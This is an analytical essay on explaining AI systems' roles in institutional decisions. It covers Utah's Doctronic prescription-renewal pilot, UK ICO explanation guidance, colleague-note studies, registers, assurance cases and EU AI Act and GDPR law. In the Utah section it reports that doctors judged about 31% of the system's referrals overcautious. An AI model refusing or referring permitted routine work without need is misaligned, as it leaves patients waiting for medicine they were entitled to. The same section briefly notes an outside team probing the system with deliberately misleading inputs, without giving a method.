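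This leaves open whether a model can hold a role or only perform its tasks. A senior clerk who sorts applications also has to object to a bad rule and answer for careless work. A model can sort applications and might send a warning about an odd case, but nobody can discipline it or take away its licence. Yao raises a similar doubt by asking whether an AI system could be a defendant in court.

Someone could reply that a role exists wherever people treat something as filling it, and that people already treat models this way. Even if we accept this, a model that takes over a person's tasks cannot take over every expectation that came with them. Unless somebody else takes on the remaining expectations, nobody will meet them.

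### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has divided up a professional role in this way and published much of the paperwork. The company Doctronic has an AI system that talks to people about their health. Under a pilot that began in January 2026, the system handles requests to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system may "legally participate in medical decision-making".

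A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system checks a prescription database for more recent prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It either recommends renewing the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 drugs. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance.

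The state had to suspend some of its own rules to allow this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can grant such an exception only if the agency regulating the profession also signs. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as the company keeps to safety and privacy terms.

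Under the agreement, the AI system has to meet Utah's requirements for telehealth providers, with some exceptions, such as the requirement to keep medical records and make them available to each patient. A doctor can be the named prescriber without contact with the patient, and the licensing division will not take action against the doctor for that alone. The company is responsible for running and monitoring the system, and patients who are harmed keep their legal remedies.

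In the later phases of the pilot, the system would assess the patient, the prescription would carry a doctor's name, and the company would be responsible for the system. None of the three would fill the whole role of a prescribing doctor, so a patient would need to know about all of them to understand who had renewed her medicine.

### Who decides what a renewal requires?

The pilot also started a dispute over who decides what the role involves. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board thinks licensed practitioners should handle renewals, because each one requires reassessing the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works.

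The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that doctors were still approving every renewal, that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, director of the AI policy office, considers setting professional boundaries his department's core expertise, since it "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

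The company described the job differently from the board. It told the state in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient, or by going through a standard set of questions. Both descriptions could be true, because the board was describing what doctors ought to do and the company was describing what they often do. A model that matched ordinary practice would meet the company's standard but could still fail the board's.

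The same disagreement affects what information the system should have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. It weighs the advantages of the record against the information that people who renew prescriptions elsewhere in American health care usually have. The State of Utah's slides for the board list stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

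### What evidence did Utah ask for?

The agreement sets out three phases, in which the doctors' checks become lighter:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Share of requests approved, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Requests by patients or pharmacists for a doctor |
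| Three | Later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

The agreement lists these measures but not the scores the system must reach. The state told the board that the system must show consistent safety in one phase before the next can begin, so officials must judge what is good enough after they have seen the results.

Before the pilot, the company had cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The first diagnosis from the company's system matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99.2%. These figures are impressive for urgent care, but deciding what to do about a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for years.

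The results from the pilot's first five months concern the right task. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, or six to seven of every 100 requests, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. When the system passed a case to a doctor on clinical grounds, doctors thought this was right 69% of the time and overcautious the rest.

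The State of Utah adds that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, since doctors differ. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. If the system failed to ask a patient about dizziness, the doctor reading its notes might approve the renewal without knowing of the omission. Their agreement would then look like evidence of safety when both had missed the same problem. To find such omissions, somebody would have to question a sample of patients independently or compare the system's notes with the patients' full medical records.

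The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents doctors of internal medicine, told the board in June that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that a tool is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses important problems, causes medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or treats some groups of patients worse than others. The state has started an independent evaluation of the company's data.

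Some of the safety evidence is reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents, and no disagreement between the system and the doctors was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

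That is a reasonable order for a safety trial, but it leaves a gap in any explanation of the model's role. The argument for this role is that patients will get their medicine more reliably and doctors will have more time. Until the state measures both, it can explain why it hopes the arrangement will be worthwhile, but it has only anecdotes to show that it is.

### Where the pilot stands

About seven months after launch, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, the state and the medical board had set up a joint working group. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some of its refusals too cautious. If the company does this, the published agreement rates will describe an earlier version of the system, and somebody will have to measure them again.

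Sources also disagree about the next phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement calls for doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. A patient deciding whether to rely on the system would want to know which is correct.

The agreement ran for twelve months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. In October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots. By then Utah had gone further and authorised another company, Nolla Health, to let an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews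 its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample.

Doctronic's system could not start a treatment, so the boundary of the role moved within a year. Utah may not have the authority to move it alone. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal review. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewals pilot. If so, an AI system holds this role partly because a regulator has chosen not to intervene.

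### What an adequate role-explanation needs

Yao leaves the question of how to measure a good role-explanation to future work and expects the social sciences to help. Yao's examples of role-explanations are mostly safeguards, such as having people review a model's decisions or planning how to regain control if it oversteps its role. An office could adopt all of them without explaining why the model suits its position. Without a standard, the office could also present a one-page description of its safeguards as a role-explanation.

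The cases so far suggest what a standard would have to include. An adequate role-explanation would have to do the following:

1. Describe the position accurately, including what the model may do, what it may not do, who gave it the position and what would happen without it. Utah's limits on drugs and new treatments are a good example. The conflicting accounts of its second phase are a bad one.

2. State what people expect of whatever fills the position, and whose expectations these are. Where people disagree, the deployer should report the disagreement and give reasons for the standard it chose. In Utah, that would mean telling patients that the medical board expects a fresh assessment at every renewal.

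3. Set a test for each important expectation before the results come in, with a result that would count as failure. An agreement rate of 91% is hard to interpret if nobody has said whether 85% would have stopped the pilot.

4. Give evidence from the place where people use the model, including how much its output changes their decisions. People with no stake in the result should check this evidence. Some expectations will also require a diagnosis of the model itself, such as a rule that a shared address must never decide whether someone gets flagged.

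5. Name who takes on the duties that the model cannot. Somebody has to hear complaints, correct mistakes and answer for harm, and the people affected need to know how to reach them.

6. Say what would lead the deployer to change or end the arrangement. Utah's AI policy office can cancel its agreement at any time and for any reason, but patients would learn more from a stated condition, such as a number of harmful renewals that would halt the pilot. The benefits office should likewise be able to work through this list and find that it ought to give the job back to a clerk.

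## How can explanation methods take in social and institutional context?

To explain its model's role, the benefits office would need facts that SHAP and similar tools do not collect, such as how often investigators overrule a flag and who corrects a wrong refusal. Someone has to record these facts, preferably before an applicant asks for them. Regulators and researchers have proposed several kinds of record, which differ mainly in who writes them and who is meant to read them.

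### Six explanations for the person affected

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, published guidance on this in May 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about individuals. It sets out six types of explanation. For the woman whose application scored 0.62, they might look like this:

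| Type | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Her two changes of address and uneven income raised her score |
| Responsibility | Which team runs the model, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which facts about her the office used, and which past cases the developer trained the model on |
| Fairness | How the office checks that the model does not put some groups at a disadvantage |
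| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the model is |
| Impact | How the office considered the model's effects on applicants, and how it monitors them |

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the guidance also distinguishes between explaining the outcome of one case and explaining how an organisation governs its model. To explain fairness, for example, the office could tell the applicant how people in a similar position fared and how it tests for bias.

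Of the six types of explanation, only the rationale depends mainly on how the model works. The developer can supply much of the information on data and performance, but the office has to supply the rest. The ICO's *What explaining AI means for your organisation* therefore advises senior executives on the staff roles, policies and documents they will need. Even so, an office could provide all six types without telling the applicant how much a flag influences its investigators, or what the office would do without a model.

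The guidance is good practice, not a statutory code, and the ICO has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) reports that regulations in force from 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In August the ICO was still preparing it, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In separate draft guidance, the ICO tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

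The six types of explanation are advice about what to tell people, and an organisation that follows this advice still has to find out whether it helps. The benefits office could send half its refused applicants a letter containing all six and the other half a letter with only the rationale. It could then compare how many in each group found a real mistake and won an appeal.

### Notes from colleagues

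Staff who act on a model's output also need to know what their colleagues did with similar outputs. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, in *Expanding Explainability* (2021), call showing staff this information "social transparency". They held four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies to decide what to show. The groups settled on who did what with the model's output, when, and why.

The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems, eight of whom worked in sales. Each interviewee played a salesperson quoting a price for software. They saw an AI recommendation of $100 and the factors behind it, named a price, and rated their confidence out of ten. Next, the interviewer showed them how many teammates had received the same recommendation and how many had sold at that price, followed by notes from three colleagues. In one note, a director explained that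 she had sold below cost to keep a customer.

After reading the notes, 26 of the 29 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3.

This doesn't show that anyone made a better decision. There was no real customer, so no price was right or wrong, and no comparison group read notes that pointed the other way. The spread of prices also shrank to just over a quarter of its original size. The interviewees may have learned something useful or copied the director. Ehsan and colleagues describe the study as formative rather than evaluative, and some of their interviewees warned about groupthink.

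The interviews are better evidence of what such notes can contain. Interviewees said they learned about things the model could not take into account, such as the pandemic or a client's internal projects. Some ended up trusting the model less and themselves more. Interviewees cared most about what a colleague had done and how it turned out, almost as much about why, and less about who had done it and when. One security analyst pointed out that people's reasoning, like a model's, is hidden from others.

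In the benefits office, a new investigator might learn from notes on past files that colleagues usually pay flagged applicants with mismatched names after phoning the landlord. No explanation of the score could include this. But if a senior colleague had wrongly refused such an applicant, the newcomer might read the note and repeat the mistake. As a safeguard for medical teams, *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) suggests that every member review a diagnosis alone before the group discusses it. The office could likewise hide the notes until the investigator has written down a first view.

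Two companies later tried notes like these at work. In *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) describe a technology company that had spent $5 million on a tool to recommend prices. The tool was 90% accurate and showed the top three factors behind each price, but only 10% of the sellers used it. Overriding it meant audits, and junior sellers didn't know which changes their managers would accept. The tool also assumed that each seller worked alone, although they sold in teams. The researchers asked the sellers to list borderline recommendations in a shared spreadsheet, along with what they had done and a tweet-length reason. Within a week, the sheet had over 400 entries and use of the tool had risen to 42%. When the company built the notes into the software, use reached 87%.

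The second company, a cybersecurity firm, had spent $10 million on a tool that recommended firewall changes, but only 2% of staff used it. Analysts all knew the story of a colleague who had followed one of its mistaken recommendations and lost her job. A month after the company added notes to the tool, 93% were using it, and use stayed at about that level for the next four months. The analysts chose to show years of experience instead of names to protect privacy. In this case the increase can't be credited to the notes alone, because the company had also renegotiated liability with the tool's vendor and changed its training.

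Both companies measured how many people used their tool, which doesn't show whether prices or firewalls improved. In a benefits office, persuading investigators to give more weight to a poor model would do harm. Still, these were large changes in real workplaces, and the technical explanations that came with both tools had not persuaded people to use them.

### A file on the whole procedure

Notes between colleagues start only once the model is in use, so they can't show why the office chose the model's target or threshold. Cobbe, Lee and Singh's proposal for reviewable decision-making covers these earlier choices too. It draws on administrative law, in which a court reviewing an official's decision looks at how the official reached it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh want the organisation to work out which records a reviewer would need for each of four stages of the process, and to keep them.

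The benefits office's commissioning file would include the minutes of the meeting where the office chose to predict investigators' findings. The software company would record where the training data came from and how it tested the model. For every application, the office would log the score, the model version, the threshold that day, what the investigator saw on screen, and the reasons for the result. A fourth file would hold audits and appeals.

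Suppose the applicant wins her appeal because the mismatched names turn out to be her maiden and married names. The appeal panel could correct her refusal using only her file, but neither the file nor an explanation of the model would help it find other flagged applicants whom the office had refused over mismatched names. The panel could look for them in the logs, and also check whether investigators had treated the same mismatch more harshly when the score was high.

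The readers of such files are mostly auditors, regulators and courts, and an applicant could hardly use them without help. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Crash investigators need a detailed record of everything the car's software did, but the driver needs to know only that the car did not recognise the cyclist. The paper recommends considering the audience, the possible harm and the law before choosing technical tools.

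Both proposals are frameworks supported by argument rather than trials. They also depend on what people write down, and even an honest investigator may not notice how much a score swayed him. To find that out, the office would still need a trial with randomly assigned flags.

### Public registers

None of this helps an applicant who doesn't know that the office uses a model. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in September 2020, and the British government has since introduced a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for its public bodies. The Department for Work and Pensions used this form for its advances model. The public body writes the entry, which covers who owns the tool, why the body uses it, how it fits into the decision, what data it needs and what could go wrong. Anyone can read the entry, including journalists and other public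 bodies considering the same software.

A register is most informative when it has one entry for each use of a model. Developers often publish a model card, a short document about a model's intended purpose, design and test results. The two offices that used the same income model, one for fraud visits and the other for offers of help, could share a model card. They would need separate register entries, because the people affected, the consequences of a mistake and the right of appeal would all differ. Federal agencies in the United States publish yearly AI inventories that also list each use separately.

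A register is a good way to tell people that a model exists, but it is weak evidence that the model suits its role. Coverage has been poor in Britain, where Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 records by that January. Entries can also go out of date. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check kept its assurances after the pilot had failed. And a department can write that staff make the final decision without reporting how often they depart from the model.

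### Assurance cases

An assurance case is an argument that a use of a model is acceptable, so it goes further than a register entry, which only describes the use. Engineers developed such cases for dangerous equipment. The operator states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. A regulator or independent assessor usually reads the case and can question the evidence or whether it supports the claim.

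The benefits office might claim that it is acceptable to use the current version of its model to choose which applications an investigator reads. It could support this with three smaller claims:

- Flagged applications are much more likely to be false than others.
- A flag does not cause investigators to refuse honest applicants.
- Anyone whom the office wrongly refuses gets the money within days.

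The first claim requires checks on a random sample of files, the second a trial with random flags, and the third the dates of appeals and payments. If the second claim were false, better results on the first would not make up for it. Making this clear is the main thing an assurance case adds to a list of facts about the model.

Other industries have long used assurance cases, sometimes badly. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore oil operators write assurance cases for safety, known as safety cases. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though its safety case had recently been reviewed. In 2009 the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had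 assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about thirty years. The benefits office could make the same mistake with a model that had caused no complaints, so it would need someone whose job was to look for flaws in the assurance case.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends explanation in two directions, outwards to the institutions around a model and inwards to the instructions that an AI agent follows.

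*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) distinguishes four layers at which AI operates in a bank. From innermost to outermost, they are the model, the software in which staff see its output, the bank's overall plan for its business and computer systems, and the laws, markets and people outside the bank. Each layer raises different problems. Exact Shapley values, for example, may take too long to compute for a fraud check that has to finish in seconds. In the outermost layer, many banks may depend on the same few technology suppliers, so a failure at one supplier could spread through the financial system, a risk that nobody would discover by studying a single bank's model.

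Evite and colleagues took the four layers from earlier research. They also interviewed twenty finance professionals about their priorities between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable, speed and cost as practical limits, and ease of understanding as decisive for whether staff adopt a tool. This is useful evidence about what banks will pay for, but the study did not test whether a four-layer explanation helps anyone, and borrowers might have ranked these priorities differently.

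Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, propose a method for explaining the organisational decisions that shape the values of generative AI systems. It uses a theory from organisational studies that institutions such as the state, the market and the professions each have their own standards for what counts as a good reason. An analyst first identifies which of these standards guided a decision by comparing it with typical patterns, interviewing people, or counting phrases such as "value for money" in documents. In later steps, the analyst examines conflicts between the standards, the existing arrangements that the system disrupts, and the harms that could follow.

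At the benefits office, this method might show that the tender for the model dealt only with savings, while the investigators judged the model by whether it respected their expertise. That would help explain why they ignored it. But counting phrases is risky, because officials may write about savings to please the finance department. Sarkar and Faik present their method as a design, illustrated with an AI tutoring system, and report no results from institutions that have used the method.

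Herrmann sees interpreting a model's output as a job for the organisation as well as for the person at the screen. He studied cases of predictive maintenance, where AI helps judge when machines need repair. In these cases, specialists interpret the output together, adapt how they work, and refine the rules for improving the system. He calls this keeping the organisation in the loop. The benefits office could hold a weekly meeting where investigators and clerks review surprising flags and tell the software company what they find.

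A meeting might not be enough if people misunderstand what kind of thing the output is. In *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization*, Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021) describe a display they built for a natural history institution, which grouped research projects by theme to suggest where departments might cooperate. Staff took the groups "as things really are" and read their existing ideas about the institution into them. Investigators who already distrusted people without a fixed address could treat a model's flags the same way.

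Agents need a more exact description because they act on it. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, propose that a description of an agent's role should cover at least the position, the area in which it applies, its duties and limits, the evidence it may use, its relation to other roles, and when it should defer, object or pass a case on. They distinguish this from telling a model to imitate a type of person. An instruction such as "Act like an experienced caseworker" would set a tone but wouldn't tell the agent what it may do.

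The description for the agent that pays or refuses grants by itself might allow it to read the form and any bank statements the applicant sent, but not her social media. It might also require the agent to write to her before refusing, and to pass the file to a person if she mentioned an eviction date. The developer could put the same text into the agent's instructions and a public register, and an auditor could compare it with the agent's logs. The logs would show whether the agent opened a forbidden database, but they might not show whether it guessed the applicant's nationality from her name and used that. Checking whether the agent followed the rule on what evidence it may use could therefore require methods that examine the model's internal activity. Ratto and colleagues leave testing their proposal to future work.

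### A role record for the benefits office

The office could combine the most useful parts of these proposals on a single page. The record below, also invented, covers a year in which the model flagged 2,000 of 10,000 applications. The last column lists what the office would need to know about the model's design or workings.

| Entry | Contents | Facts about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicts from thirty facts whether an investigator would record an irregularity | Its target, inputs and version |
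| Authority | May send a file to an investigator. May not refuse a grant | None |
| Effect of a flag | Nine extra days' wait on average. In a trial on closed files, a flag raised refusals from 20% to 35% for honest claims and from 60% to 80% for false ones | None |
| Overruling | Any investigator may approve a flagged application, with written reasons. Investigators approved 1,100 of the 2,000 | The main factors behind each score, so that investigators can judge it |
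| Evidence of fitness | Full checks on random samples found false claims in 88 of 400 flagged files and 12 of 400 others | Proof that a shared address cannot decide whether someone gets flagged |
| Answering for errors | The head of the office corrects wrong refusals within five days. The software company repairs faults in the program | The cause of an error, if the program may be at fault |
| Withdrawal | The office stops using the model if a flag raises refusals of honest claims by more than 10 points, or if the company changes the model without new tests | Notice of every change |

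The evidence of fitness looks good on its own, but it leaves out how flags affect investigators' decisions. In the samples, 22% of flagged applications were false, compared with 3% of the others. If those rates held all year, there were about 440 false claims among the flagged files and 240 among the rest, so the model flagged nearly two thirds of the false claims. It also flagged about 1,560 honest applicants. In the trial, a flag raised refusals of honest claims by 15 percentage points. If live cases are similar, about 230 honest people lost a grant that the same investigators would have paid if they had not seen a flag.

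The office set its limit at 10 points, so it should stop using the model. It doesn't need Shapley values to reach this conclusion. How the model works might matter again when the office looks for a remedy. For example, the investigators may have reacted to an alarming word on the screen, such as "undeclared", when that factor had hardly affected the score. The office could then change the display and repeat the trial.

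An applicant would not need the whole page. When the office refuses her application, it could send her the reasons for her score, an explanation of what a flag does, and the name of the person who corrects errors.

### Paperwork, cost and secrecy

Staff who already fill in too many forms may doubt that another one will change anything. At the company with the pricing tool, managers and engineers objected to new questionnaires, and a developer called a 36-item fact sheet "too much trouble for too little value". Yet the company's sellers made 400 entries in a spreadsheet in a week, even though it took them out of their usual software. They wrote short notes and got something useful back from their colleagues. A role record would also have to be useful to the office, which should delete any entry that nobody consults or acts on.

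An organization must also decide who keeps the record up to date. When Ehsan and colleagues asked 23 staff at the cybersecurity company about their method, which examines the technical and social sides of a tool in turn, participants liked the cooperation between departments but worried that nobody was responsible for the individual parts. One feared that teams would "end up playing hot potato". Participants suggested giving responsibility to the group with the most to lose if something went wrong. In the benefits office, applicants have the most to lose, but they can't maintain the record, so the head of the office would have to.

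The 800 full checks behind the evidence of fitness would take 1,600 hours at two hours each, or roughly a year's work for one investigator. When the ICO looked into why businesses did not explain AI decisions, the businesses blamed a lack of resources more than technical difficulty, according to ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions*. Beaudouin and colleagues argue that an explanation is worth providing only if its total benefits to society exceed its costs. By that standard, a few lines of explanation are enough for a model that sorts the office's post, while the full checks are justified for one that may deprive 230 honest households of their rent money each year.

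Technical explanations have to pass the same test. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) cautions that software for doctors may not meet clinical needs any better with these explanations than without them. A deployer with a small budget could sometimes do more good by spending it on examining a random sample of cases instead.

Companies may refuse to reveal how their models work. This hinders a role record less than a mechanistic explanation, because the office can measure delays, overrulings and the effect of a flag without inspecting the model. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) makes the same point about notes from colleagues, which staff can attach to the output of a completely closed system. The office does need to know the target, the inputs and when the model changes, and it can make disclosing these a condition of the contract. If a vendor still refuses,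 the office should leave the entry visibly blank. The researchers at the pricing company found the empty parts of their model documentation as useful as the full ones, because they showed what the company did not know. At the cybersecurity company, managers who learned that they could not inspect the vendor's model renegotiated who would be liable for its mistakes.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the office published its threshold and weights, people making false claims could adjust their forms to stay below 0.5. The office could show those details to an auditor and publish the rest.

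The hardest problem is that deployers write most of these records about themselves. The office chose its own limit of 10 points and could quietly raise it to 20. Investigators who know managers will read their notes may write what the managers want to see. One of the security analysts whom Ehsan and colleagues interviewed also warned that some organisations would use such notes for surveillance. The office could publish its limits before each trial, so that outsiders would notice if it changed them, and let someone else choose which files to check. An auditor could pick fifty refusals at random, phone the applicants, and compare their accounts with the log.

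## What does the law require to be explained?

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can require the deployer to explain clearly "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the most important parts of the decision. The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), instead entitles people to information about the "logic involved" in an automated decision. American rules differ again, so an explanation that satisfies one of these laws may not satisfy another.

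### Who owes an explanation under Article 86?

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act treated AI much as other laws treat dangerous products and contained no right to an explanation. The European Parliament added one in June 2023. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, calls it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense for people affected by AI. Christiane Wendehorst had proposed such rights in an earlier opinion for the same ministry, so she is a sympathetic interpreter.

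The duty to explain falls on the deployer, and it applies when three conditions hold:

- The system is a high-risk one from Annex III, a list of uses that includes assessing students, choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits. The list also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but Article 86 leaves these out.
- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output.
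- The decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

EU or national law can make exceptions. Article 86 also gives way where another EU law already provides the same right.

If the benefits office were in an EU country, its model would probably be on the list. To comply, the office might tell the applicant that her file went to an investigator because of her score, that he saw the score and the main factors behind it, and that he refused her application because the names on her documents did not match. The office knows all this without asking the software company, which is a good reason to put the duty to explain on the deployer.

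The office might reply that it refused her because of the names, not the score. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, supports this reply by describing the right as covering decisions based mainly on a system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner read Article 86 more broadly. They think it covers any use of the output that by its nature could materially influence the result, which would include showing a score to an investigator. Their reading is more workable, because the applicant can't tell whether the refusal was based mainly on her score until somebody explains how the score affected the decision.

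### Systems that may be exempt

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions, which Kowalski sets out in *AI Act* (2026): it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. A program that separated scanned bank statements from tenancy agreements would probably qualify.

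The developer judges whether its own system is exempt, but still has to register it in an EU database. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) warns that developers could use the exemptions to keep systems out of the high-risk category, in which case nobody would have to explain them under Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that a system falls outside Article 86 if it qualifies for the exemption when the developer supplies it, but that the deployer of a high-risk system can't avoid explaining it by claiming to have used it only in a minor way.

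Under the Act, an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The benefits model does this, so the software company should not be able to avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the model merely prepares files for the investigators.

The test is flawed for systems that do not profile anyone, because a developer has to judge a system's influence before selling it, and that influence depends partly on the buyer's staff. In the invented example, the same flag hardly mattered in the northern office but decided many cases in the southern one, and no developer could have learned this from the model.

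The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the draft, having a person involved does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk, though it may support an argument that the system does only preparatory work. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) adds that the exemption could be narrower than many developers expect. Kowalski wrote in August that the final version should appear by the end of the year.

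### When does the right begin?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly to give companies more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties that result from that classification. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone.

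This leaves it unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the amendment does not change the starting dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address. On that view, the right has existed since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* before the amendment.

But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in Chapter III. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that the Commission's draft guidelines confirm this rule starts in December 2027. Until then, there may be no legally high-risk systems for people to ask about.

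Article 111(2), which the amendment rewrote, also supports the later date. It covers high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the Chapter III rules start. The Act will apply to their suppliers and deployers only if the design changes significantly after that date. If the systems are intended for public authorities, however, suppliers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Taken literally, the benefits office could buy its model today, leave the design unchanged, and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 until 2030.

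It is unsettled when Article 86 starts to apply. A court could reason that Annex III is enough to identify the systems, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to postpone Article 86. The wording of Article 111(2) makes the later date more likely, at least for systems already in use. For now, people in the EU have a safer claim under the GDPR.

### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, companies seemed able to avoid these rules easily, because one company could calculate a score and leave the decision to another.

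The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which facts it had used or how it weighted them. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

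In 2018, OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The EU court considered the three conditions in Article 22. It interpreted "decision" broadly, so the term can include the result of a credit calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The effect on OQ was also serious enough, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. A score counts as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

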